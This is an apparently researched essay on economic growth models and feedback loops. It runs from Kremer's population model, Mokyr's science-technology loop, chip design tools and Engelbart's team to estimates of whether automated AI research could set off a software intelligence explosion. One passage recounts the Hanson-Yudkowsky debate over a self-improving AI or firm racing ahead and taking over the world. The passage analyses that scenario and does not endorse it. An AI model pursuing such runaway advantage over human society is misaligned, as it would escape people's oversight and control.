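In the 1990s, Young, Peretto and other theorists who resisted Jones's conclusion built second-wave endogenous growth models, which distinguish two kinds of innovation. Vertical innovation makes an existing product better or cheaper to produce, and horizontal innovation adds a new product. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and each product improves by 2% a year. When the population doubles, the extra researchers start new product lines, because an inventor needs a monopoly to earn back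 the cost of inventing. There are now 200 products with ten researchers each, and each still improves by 2% a year. Research effort has doubled and growth hasn't changed, even though no problem has become harder.

In this simple version, a better tool raises growth permanently. If it doubles what each researcher achieves, and firms don't respond by spreading out further, every product improves by 4% a year from then on.

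Bloom and his colleagues studied single products such as chips and corn partly to rule out the possibility that research effort was only spreading across more products, in which case effort per product should have stayed flat. By 2021 Jones thought the evidence had ruled it out. Trammell (2026), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks the question is still open. He cites a 2025 paper by Philippe Aghion and others, which points out that entrepreneurs may replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity would then fall for every product studied for long enough, even if the economy could keep growing with constant effort per product.

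Trammell has found a different problem with these models, which he calls excess variety. If 1,000 researchers improve 100 products by 2% a year, the same people working on only 50 products would improve them by 4%. Buyers would lose some variety, but the models have to let more of the remaining products make up for that loss. Otherwise a country that stopped adding products because its population stopped growing would be badly off. If losing half the products cost 10% of income, the faster growth would make up for it in a little over five years. Further halvings would raise growth to 8%, then 16%. Taken literally, the models allow infinite output in almost no time.

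In almost all of these models, concentrating research on fewer products would be enormously valuable, even though real products don't come in infinitely divisible ranges and researchers can't change fields overnight. Any government, large company or foundation could have tried it at any time. Trammell finds it implausible that such a large gain was available all along. This is a good reason to doubt the models in their usual form, though he considers two ways to keep them.

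Trammell says that only Young's original 1998 version escapes the problem. In that version, progress on a single product rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers working on it, so going from 1,000 researchers to a million would speed it up by only about a third. A tool that works like extra researchers would therefore raise each product's growth permanently, but by a tiny amount, and most of its benefit would be a one-off increase in the variety of products. Only a tool that shortened steps that no team could speed up would do much more. If AI automated all work, growth would keep rising as robots built more robots, but perhaps slowly.

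The other possibility is that the world has wasted most of its research on near-duplicate products. In that case, automated researchers that coordinated well could bring extremely fast growth, even if they were no more numerous or clever than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell thinks this is much less likely.

In Jones's model, the gain from a single tool always fades, but full automation would raise growth more than in Young's. Growth in Jones's model is slow because researchers are scarce, so machines that supplied unlimited research labour would speed it up dramatically. Someone who rejects rising difficulty and uses Young's model instead would therefore expect a small permanent effect from an ordinary tool and a less explosive effect from AI.

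### Evidence that separates the two accounts

The two accounts make different predictions about research effort on a single product. In a second-wave model without replacement, effort shouldn't rise over time, but in chips and corn it rose many times over, which is enough to reject this simple version. Testing Aghion's version requires comparing new product lines with older ones at the same age. If difficulty resets, researchers in the first decade of a new field should achieve as much as their predecessors did in the first decade of an older one. If difficulty accumulates across the economy, each new field should start out harder.

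Nobody has yet made that comparison across enough fields to settle the question, and the partial evidence is mixed. The recovery in disruptive AI papers and IT patents is consistent with a reset. But listed companies can abandon exhausted products, and most still got less sales growth per researcher from one decade to the next. That is some evidence against a full reset, though it is weaker if rivals' innovations were reducing their sales.

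A more direct test would hold research effort constant and measure growth, which should fade if β is above zero and continue in a second-wave model. Cotton and wheat came close to this test, and their yields grew steadily for long periods while research effort stayed flat. But their breeders could borrow methods from the fast-growing research on corn and soybeans, and outside gains of this kind can sustain growth for decades in Jones's model too. Data on whole countries don't settle the question either, because the share of people doing research has kept rising even where population growth has slowed.

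Trammell guesses that rising difficulty accounts for most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity. He gives the second-wave models some weight, mainly because many growth theorists still accept them. He also mentions explanations from neither school, such as red tape and a less ambitious research culture, which Patrick Collison, a founder of the progress studies movement, proposed in 2019. These would show up as a falling δ, and reform could restore it, but if β is above zero, that would also be a one-off gain. They may explain part of the decline in some countries. But the US figures began falling in the 1930s, and research productivity has also fallen at German and Chinese firms, so a cause particular to recent American institutions can't explain most of the decline.

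## Have tools that improve tools ever sustained their own progress?

If discoveries keep getting harder, steady growth requires ever more research effort or ever better tools. A self-reinforcing loop could supply these itself, and several such loops have run for decades or longer. How well they sustained themselves depended on how much of each gain went into producing further gains, and on what people still had to add from outside.

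### More people, more ideas, more food

The longest-running loop is between people and ideas, and it involves no laboratory tools. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models most of human history this way. In the simplest version of the model, each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people invent twice as much. A better plough or a new crop then raises incomes, but only until population growth brings them back to their old level. The larger population has more ideas, and the process repeats.

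If this is right, the percentage growth rate rises as the population grows. That is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays the same. The table gives some of the population estimates that Kremer used.

| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth in the following period | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
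| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

The last column would be constant if the model fitted perfectly. It varies about threefold, while population growth rose more than 400-fold between 10,000 BC and the 1960s. The table leaves out some centuries of poor growth, such as 1200 to 1400, when the Mongol invasions and the Black Death kept population from growing. Using all the data, Kremer estimated that each extra billion people raised growth by about half a percentage point.

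Progress sped up even though ideas were probably getting harder to find, because each gain in technology supported so many more people. If landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people. One of his calibrations is equivalent to a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2, where a λ above 1 means that people helped one another more than they duplicated work. With those values, a 1% advance raised the research needed for the next percentage point of growth by 0.6% but supplied 3% more potential inventors. With a β of 3 and a λ of 1, the extra people would only just have kept up with the rising difficulty, and population would have grown at a steady rate.

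The figures for early populations are rough, and technology could have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been isolated from one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population drives technology, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by 1500. The ranking in 1500 did match the ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by the hunters and gatherers of mainland Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have had only a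 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

Five regions are a small sample, and a larger landmass probably had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking without any feedback loop. The model also fits the population densities less well than their ranking. Kremer's calibration gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre in 1500, while the estimate he used was 0.36.

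The loop weakened when greater output stopped leading to faster population growth. Incomes began to rise once technology improved faster than population could grow. At first, richer families had more surviving children. Beyond a certain income they had fewer, partly because parents' time had become more valuable and partly because they spent more on each child's education. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. In 1960, three electrical engineers had extrapolated the earlier acceleration, presumably as a joke, to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

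Technology kept improving after birth rates fell, but people took most of the gain as income. Research effort then grew because a larger share of the population worked on research, and as Charles Jones pointed out, that share cannot rise forever.

### Why inventions stopped petering out

Kremer's model depends on the number of people who might have an idea, but the economic historian Joel Mokyr doubts that numbers matter so much. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005), he points out that China's population tripled between 1685 and 1790, and that Ireland's took off after 1750 much as Britain's did, yet neither had an industrial revolution. Small changes in the number of creative people may matter more than the size of the population. Kremer's model can accommodate these cases because ideas cross borders and a country can grow rich on inventions made elsewhere,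 which is why he tested isolated regions. But then population can't explain why industry took off in Britain in particular.

Mokyr's own explanation is a loop between two kinds of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works, such as the fact that microbes spoil food. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing something, such as how to preserve soup. People can invent a technique by trial and error without understanding it, but they soon run out of improvements because they don't know which changes are worth trying. Medieval Europe produced the mechanical clock, movable type and cast iron, but each burst of invention faded.

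The famous inventions of the late 1700s could also have produced only a one-off gain. Mokyr imagines a Europe that switched from wool to cotton, from muscle to steam engines and from expensive to plentiful iron, and then stopped there. Instead, engineers kept improving the new techniques after 1820 and carried them into other industries. Growth in income per person rose from 0.15% or 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution to 1.5% or more.

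In steam power, the loop is easy to follow:

1. Blacksmiths, millwrights and instrument makers built the early engines with very little theory.
2. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, compared the fuel use of high-pressure and low-pressure engines and arrived at an early form of the second law of thermodynamics.
3. James Joule, a brewer's son from industrial Lancashire, measured how much work converts into how much heat, and Rudolf Clausius reconciled his results with Carnot's. By 1850 thermodynamics was a science.
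4. William Rankine's manual of 1859 explained it to engineers, who used it to make better engines.

Food canning took longer. Nicolas Appert found in 1795 that food kept if he heated it in a sealed bottle, but nobody knew why. The question became part of a long scientific debate, which Louis Pasteur's work on microbes settled in the 1860s. Scientists could then work out the best temperature for each food. One of them proposed raising the temperature for canned peas from 232 to 242 degrees Fahrenheit, and the share of spoiled cans fell from 5% to 0.07%.

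Instruments also contributed to the loop. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 gave chemists a steady electric current, which they used to isolate one element after another. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of 1830 helped Pasteur and others establish the germ theory of disease.

These are selected successes, and a historian could probably find examples of feedback in earlier centuries too. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, looked for the change in about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged 55 words, so they served as short summaries. He used a language model to compare each title with earlier and later ones and estimate how innovative it was and how much it borrowed from other fields. In the early 1600s, scientific titles that borrowed from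 practical fields, and practical titles that borrowed from science, were no more innovative than others, and sometimes less. The relationship turned positive around 1740, about when Mokyr placed it. Borrowing from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry and travel writing, showed no such pattern.

The result supports Mokyr's timing, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself. Koschnick measured whether borrowing went together with innovation, not how fast knowledge grew, and innovative writers may have borrowed more simply because they read more widely. Even if science made inventors more productive and inventions helped scientists in return, each round could have brought a smaller gain than the last. Such a loop would still fit Mokyr's definition of positive feedback, in which growth in one kind of knowledge raises the productivity of work on the other.

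Growth since then suggests a feedback loop strong enough to sustain progress but too weak to keep speeding it up. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. In the United States it then stayed near 2%, even though each generation had far more researchers than the last.

The loop also needed support from outside. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, writes that technology would have hit diminishing returns if it had relied only on spreading best practice and learning on the job. He also suggests that science and technology may both have depended on a third set of causes, including institutions that made new knowledge public and easy to find, and the Enlightenment belief that people could get richer by understanding nature.

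### Computers that design computers

Chips are the clearest modern case of a technology that helps make its successor. Engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. The chip industry estimated what this software was worth in a series of forecasts called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

A chip's logic consists of gates, small circuits of about four transistors that each perform a simple logical operation. By 1990 engineers had begun to describe in code how data should move through the chip, and software turned the description into gates, so they no longer had to draw gates one at a time. One designer could then complete about 4,000 gates a year. ITRS's *Design* (2001) includes estimates by the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest of how much each later advance added to designers' productivity.

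| Year | Advance | Gain in productivity | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Software that places the gates and routes the wires between them | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who take one block through every stage of design | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks from earlier chips | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 39% | 56,000 |
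| 2001 | One set of linked tools from the coded description to the finished layout | 64% | 91,000 |

Each advance raised productivity once, and together they made designers 23 times as productive in 11 years. The biggest gain came from reusing old designs, which is a very direct way of using output as input. But the 1995 advance was a new way of dividing the work, so not all of the gain came from computers.

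The roadmap turns these figures into costs. A chip for a handheld computer in 2001 had 3 million gates, which would take one designer 33 years at 91,000 gates a year. An engineer and her software cost about $460,000 a year, so the design cost about $15 million. At the productivity of 1990 it would have cost $342 million. Companies would have designed a simpler chip rather than pay that, so the difference of $327 million isn't money that anyone saved.

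Ten years later the gap was far wider. ITRS's *Design* (2011) estimates that designing the hardware of a typical portable device's chip cost $25.7 million, and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances made since 1993. Designers had become about 300 times as productive as in 1990.

Designing a chip still took no less time or money. The typical chip had grown from 3 million to 49 million gates since 2001, about 16-fold, while designers' productivity had risen about 13-fold. By the roadmap's method, designing the typical chip took about 41 designer-years, up from 33 in 2001. Each designer-year had also become more expensive, as salaries rose by 2% to 5% in most years. Including the software that has to run on the chip, the total cost was $39.8 million. Productivity had to more than double with each new generation of manufacturing technology to keep design costs from growing exponentially.

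So a large gain came back to designers, and larger chips used it up. Three features of the work kept the loop from doing better:

- Design software doesn't make transistors smaller. That takes advances in manufacturing, which received most of the industry's investment. Simulations help there too, for instance by correcting the patterns that factories print on silicon, but the factories themselves still have to exist.
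- A faster computer improves a layout less than one might expect. Finding the best arrangement of millions of gates is too hard for any computer, so the software settles for approximations.
- Somebody has to check that the design works before a factory makes it. In 2001 microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking designs as creating them, and ITRS described this step as a bottleneck at crisis point in 2011.

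The cost figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints at an industry conference that the roadmap's cost chart was based on one company's inputs and a single design. The chart's compilers also wanted the industry to spend more on design tools, so they had a reason to emphasize the savings. A Japanese group's estimate of designers' productivity in 1999 was 6 to 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's, so the true gain could be even larger. These doubts don't change the conclusion that chips grew about as fast as designers' productivity, which is why design teams didn't shrink.

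Despite these leaks, chips improved quickly for half a century. Better chips were tools for designing the next ones, and their sales paid for the research. But the engineers came from outside this loop, and keeping up with Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A self-sustaining loop would have kept up the pace without the added researchers.

### Engelbart's plan

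Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, wanted machines that made people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better machines. In 1962 he set out a plan for "augmenting human intellect". In a passage that Nielsen (2015) reproduces, he defined this as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. He wanted people to combine their hunches and feel for a situation with better concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids, rather than rely on a collection of clever tricks.

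Engelbart's team used its own tools to develop the next ones. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco, years or decades before most people had any of them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used this history in an argument with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI system could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson imagined a firm whose tools improve one another so fast that it can more or less take over the world. Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of. He had recognised the potential of computers early, had a skilled team, and had foreseen in detail what the tools would look like.

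Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* that the tools Engelbart's team built didn't make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights to be effective, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart's team had not.

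This is one case, and the team's tools had only a few years to improve before the money ran out. It is good evidence that a small group with the right idea and an early lead doesn't automatically extend that lead. It is weaker evidence about tool-improvement loops in general, since nobody knows what the team would have done with twenty more years of funding.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's tools couldn't have set off runaway progress, but gave a different reason. The tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work, and most of the work is invisible. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping a page, but a writer's main problem is to think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart had overestimated the effort writers spend on typing by a factor of ten, a tool he expected to make them 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. The same would be true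 of tool designers. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A compiler that optimises its own code may run 50% faster, but it is no better at optimising, so the gain comes only once.

This is close to Brooks's argument that tools remove only the accidental part of programming. Yudkowsky added a second limit, which applies to any small group. If a team produces 1% of the progress it relies on, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart's team depended on other people's chips, programming languages and research, and could not improve any of these much by itself.

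The numbers in both arguments are suppositions. Hanson doubted that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, especially at making better computer tools. The roadmap gives that doubt some support. Chip designers became hundreds of times as productive by their own measure, so in their field the tools did much more than speed up typing. But chips also became much harder to design, which held the designers back. A loop can therefore fall short either because tools do little for the people who make tools, as Yudkowsky thought of Engelbart's, or because they help a great deal but the work gets harder and cancels the gain.

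Yudkowsky later made this the central question about AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he focuses on the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further a system improves by using its abilities to improve itself.

### Was the whole computer industry the loop?

Several readers thought both men were looking at the wrong team. In their view, Engelbart's plan had succeeded, but other people had carried it out. Computers, networks and search engines had made engineers everywhere more capable, and nobody could have laid out a two-billion-transistor chip without the previous generation of computers. One reader concluded that the runaway process was already happening and that we don't notice it because we are inside it.

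Yudkowsky replied that humanity as a whole is indeed racing ahead of the rest of the living world, but that this is little evidence of whether one system could race ahead of human society. The distinction is fair, but in making it he concedes that the larger loop exists.

The readers' objection does show that a loop's strength depends on where we draw its boundary. Engelbart's team got most of its tools from outside, so very little of what it achieved could feed back into its work. The computer industry made its own chips and much of its own software, so more fed back, although it still relied on new engineers. The loop between people and ideas included the whole human population, and every advance could support more inventors. It was the only one of these loops that clearly accelerated for thousands of years, but it was extremely slow because inventors had to be born and grow up.

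Drawing a wide boundary around a loop doesn't make it self-sustaining, however. The chip industry's steady exponential progress could have come from a strong loop, or from a weaker one to which people kept adding researchers and money. Since people did add both, we can't tell from the industry's record what the loop would have achieved alone.

Another reader thought AI would be different because a self-improving AI would need only itself. Each generation of computers makes the next easier to develop, but development also takes factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled work that the tools can't do by themselves. Hanson asked why such an AI should be so much more autonomous than a team improving its own tools.

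The reader's claim was too strong, since an AI system needs chips and electricity to run and to test its ideas, and it doesn't make either by itself. But Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, and AI can take over some of it, so Hanson's comparison is weaker for AI than for the mouse. How much weaker depends on how much of the work AI does and how soon the remaining steps slow progress.

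## How strong must a loop be to sustain itself?

People still had to supply the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools. Suppose instead that AI systems did all the research that goes into better AI software. Improvements would still get harder to find, so the loop would sustain itself only if better software added research effort at least as fast as the work got harder. The idea production function gives the exact threshold.

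### Researchers that run on chips

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its compute, C, and on the efficiency of its software, A, which is the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute. If a better algorithm halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then

S = C × A

Replacing S in the idea production function, dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β), gives

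dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When A doubles, the company has twice as many researchers, which multiplies growth by 2^λ, but the next improvement is harder to find, which divides growth by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio of the two is the returns to research:

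r = λ / β

r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is true whether humans or AI do the research, so the record of human researchers can be used to estimate r before AI takes over their work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through the possible outcomes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, and further doublings allow four, then eight. The outcome depends on how many papers each new doubling takes. In the table, that number triples, doubles or rises by half each time.

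| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers triple (r = 0.63) | Papers double (r = 1) | Papers rise by half (r = 1.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

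With r below 1, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. With r at 1, software doubles every two months for as long as r stays there, even without growth in outside inputs. With r above 1, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings would take only eight months. Forecasters call this case a software intelligence explosion. They generally expect the equation to describe progress well for a while and then fail, not that software would become infinitely good in the eighth month.

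A loop that fizzles out can still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that the best AI systems were improving at a similar yearly rate when they wrote, including the growth in hardware and spending. They also note that r could stay near 1 for a reason other than coincidence, if people restricted AI research whenever it seemed too fast and relaxed the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened COVID lockdowns.

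### Below the threshold, a loop only amplifies

In practice compute keeps growing. Suppose it grows at a steady rate c. We can write the growth rate of software as the fraction δ C^λ / A^(β−λ), and it stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast. So λc equals (β−λ)g, which rearranges to

g = (λc/β) / (1 − r)

λc/β is the growth that extra compute would bring if better software didn't add researchers. The loop multiplies that growth by 1/(1−r), which is 2 when r is 0.5. If λ is 1, β is 2 and compute grows by 30% a year, software improves by 15% a year without the loop and by 30% a year with it. When compute stops growing, software growth fades towards zero with or without the loop.

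The multiplier is the total gain after all passes round the loop, relative to the initial gain. When r is 0.5, each pass adds about half as much as the one before, so a 10% improvement from outside the loop grows to about 20%.

The same calculation applies to a tool from outside the loop. If the tool doubles δ, the long-run gain is 2^(1/β) when people do the research and 2^(1/(β−λ)) when AI does it, because better software then also adds researchers. The table compares the two gains with λ = 1.

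| r | Growth from extra compute, multiplied by | Gain from the tool if people do the research | Gain from the tool if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.26 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.74 times | 16 times |
| 1 | no limit | 2 times | growth doubles permanently |

In the first three rows, the tool gives a one-off gain, which is very large at an r of 0.8, and growth then returns to its old rate. At an r of 1, the loop behaves like Romer's economy, and one better tool permanently raises the growth rate. Above 1, a tool that doubles δ halves the time to every later milestone, so the eight months in Eth and Davidson's example would become four.

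### One threshold, several notations

Every estimate of r below is the ratio λ/β, but Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can otherwise differ. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the ratio is 0.33 and Ord's exponent is −1. An r of 0 in Ord's notation means that software improves by the same amount every year, while a ratio of 0 means that extra research effort doesn't speed up progress at all.

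*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a route through the diagram is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the routes from better algorithms back to faster improvement in algorithms add up to more than 1. The simple model has two such routes. Past discoveries contribute 1 − β directly, and the larger staff of AI researchers contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The paper's rough calibration puts the total below 1 but rising.

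A third version borrows its name from epidemics. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a recursive reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, σ is how fast that research gets harder, and χ (chi) is the share of the gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system. If the whole gain survives, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals r. If r is 1.5 and only 60% of each gain survives, R is 0.9 and the loop can't sustain itself. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress but don't change R.

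Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The pair then has an R of 1.1. This is a mathematical result, and Burtsev does not estimate how much real companies gain from one another.

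### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. They usually measure efficiency by how much compute a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Compute has a natural unit, so this measure depends less on the choice of scale than direct measures of ability do. Ord illustrates the problem with chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly constant pace. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

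Eth and Davidson collected estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The table also includes two estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists along with the range for chess.

| What researchers improved | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Solvers for linear programming, a type of planning problem | 1.1 | – |
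| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Programs that learn by trial and error | 1.6 | – |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they have serious weaknesses. Chess programs and logic solvers have little in common with language models. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort, so the estimates would be wrong if the average researcher became better or worse. Most of the estimates also measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

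Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. They thought r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities as well as efficiency. That gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where compute stays fixed, because growing compute may have produced part of the past progress. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later settled on an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

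The newest estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). It measures gains in the compute needed to run a system, using the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. These data cover only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pooled the result with three estimates based on training. In the pooled estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

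Tadepalli also requires a second return to exceed 1, because efficient AI researchers are little use if people still have to do essential tasks. This capability return is a measure of how fast the human share of the work shrinks. He estimated it from the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then fitted a curve to the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks. According to that curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

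The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It depends heavily on those 96 tasks, which may not resemble the mix of work inside a laboratory, and on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so it is more likely to be the obstacle.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The figure depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and sources disagree about that by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

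### Chips and factories

So far compute has been an outside input, but AI could help improve that too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three loops. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and prepares better training data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design and research work of chip companies, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots build more chip factories, run them and mine the raw materials.

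When two loops run together, their values of r add. If research effort grows at some rate, software efficiency grows at that rate times software's r, and chip quality grows at that rate times the r for chips. Effort is the product of software efficiency and compute, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If software has an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.6, neither loop can sustain itself alone, but their combined r is 1.3, so progress accelerates.

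The table gives each loop's time lag, the rough odds that it would accelerate progress by itself, and how much it could raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency). Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also explains the odds, which leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Time lag | Odds of acceleration | Room to improve before physical limits |
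|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | about a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to put a design into factories and print chips | 65% | about a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | about a hundred-thousand-fold on Earth |

The odds rise to about 90% for all three loops together. The loop most likely to pass the threshold is also the slowest, so a high r doesn't mean that acceleration would come soon. The odds for the three loops are also less independent than the separate rows suggest, because all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research.

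For chip production, r is at least 1 if twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though better mining methods have made up for scarcity in the past.

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5, counting all spending on chip research. It cuts this to 3, assuming people's thinking makes up 60% of research inputs, then doubles the result to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It then lowers r to about 4 because chip research is getting harder, and lowers it further because experts think current chip-making methods are close to their limits.

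The starting figure fits the β of 0.2 that Bloom and his colleagues found for chips, which gives an r of 5 when λ is 1. Chips still never produced runaway progress, because the engineers who improved them came from outside the loop. A high r leads to acceleration only when the technology itself provides the research effort, and chips could not do that until AI could do some of the research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. It models technological loops, in which many fields of research improve one another's tools, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to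 infinite growth within six years. This suggests that small contributions from outside software can matter a lot. But the simulation is only as reliable as the trends it is based on, and the estimates of r for software are consistent with growth either fizzling out or exploding.

### Can AI researchers manage without more chips for experiments?

AI researchers need compute both to think and to test their ideas. If thinking makes up 60% of the input to software research and experiments the other 40%, and compute for experiments stays fixed, r falls to 60% of its value. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 would become 0.64. His model omits this effect because it counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers.

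Growing compute may also have made discoveries easier in the past. Each generation of chips let researchers try algorithms that had been impractical at smaller scales and make the easy improvements at each new scale. A company with a fixed set of chips would use up the easy improvements at one scale and have no new scale to move to.

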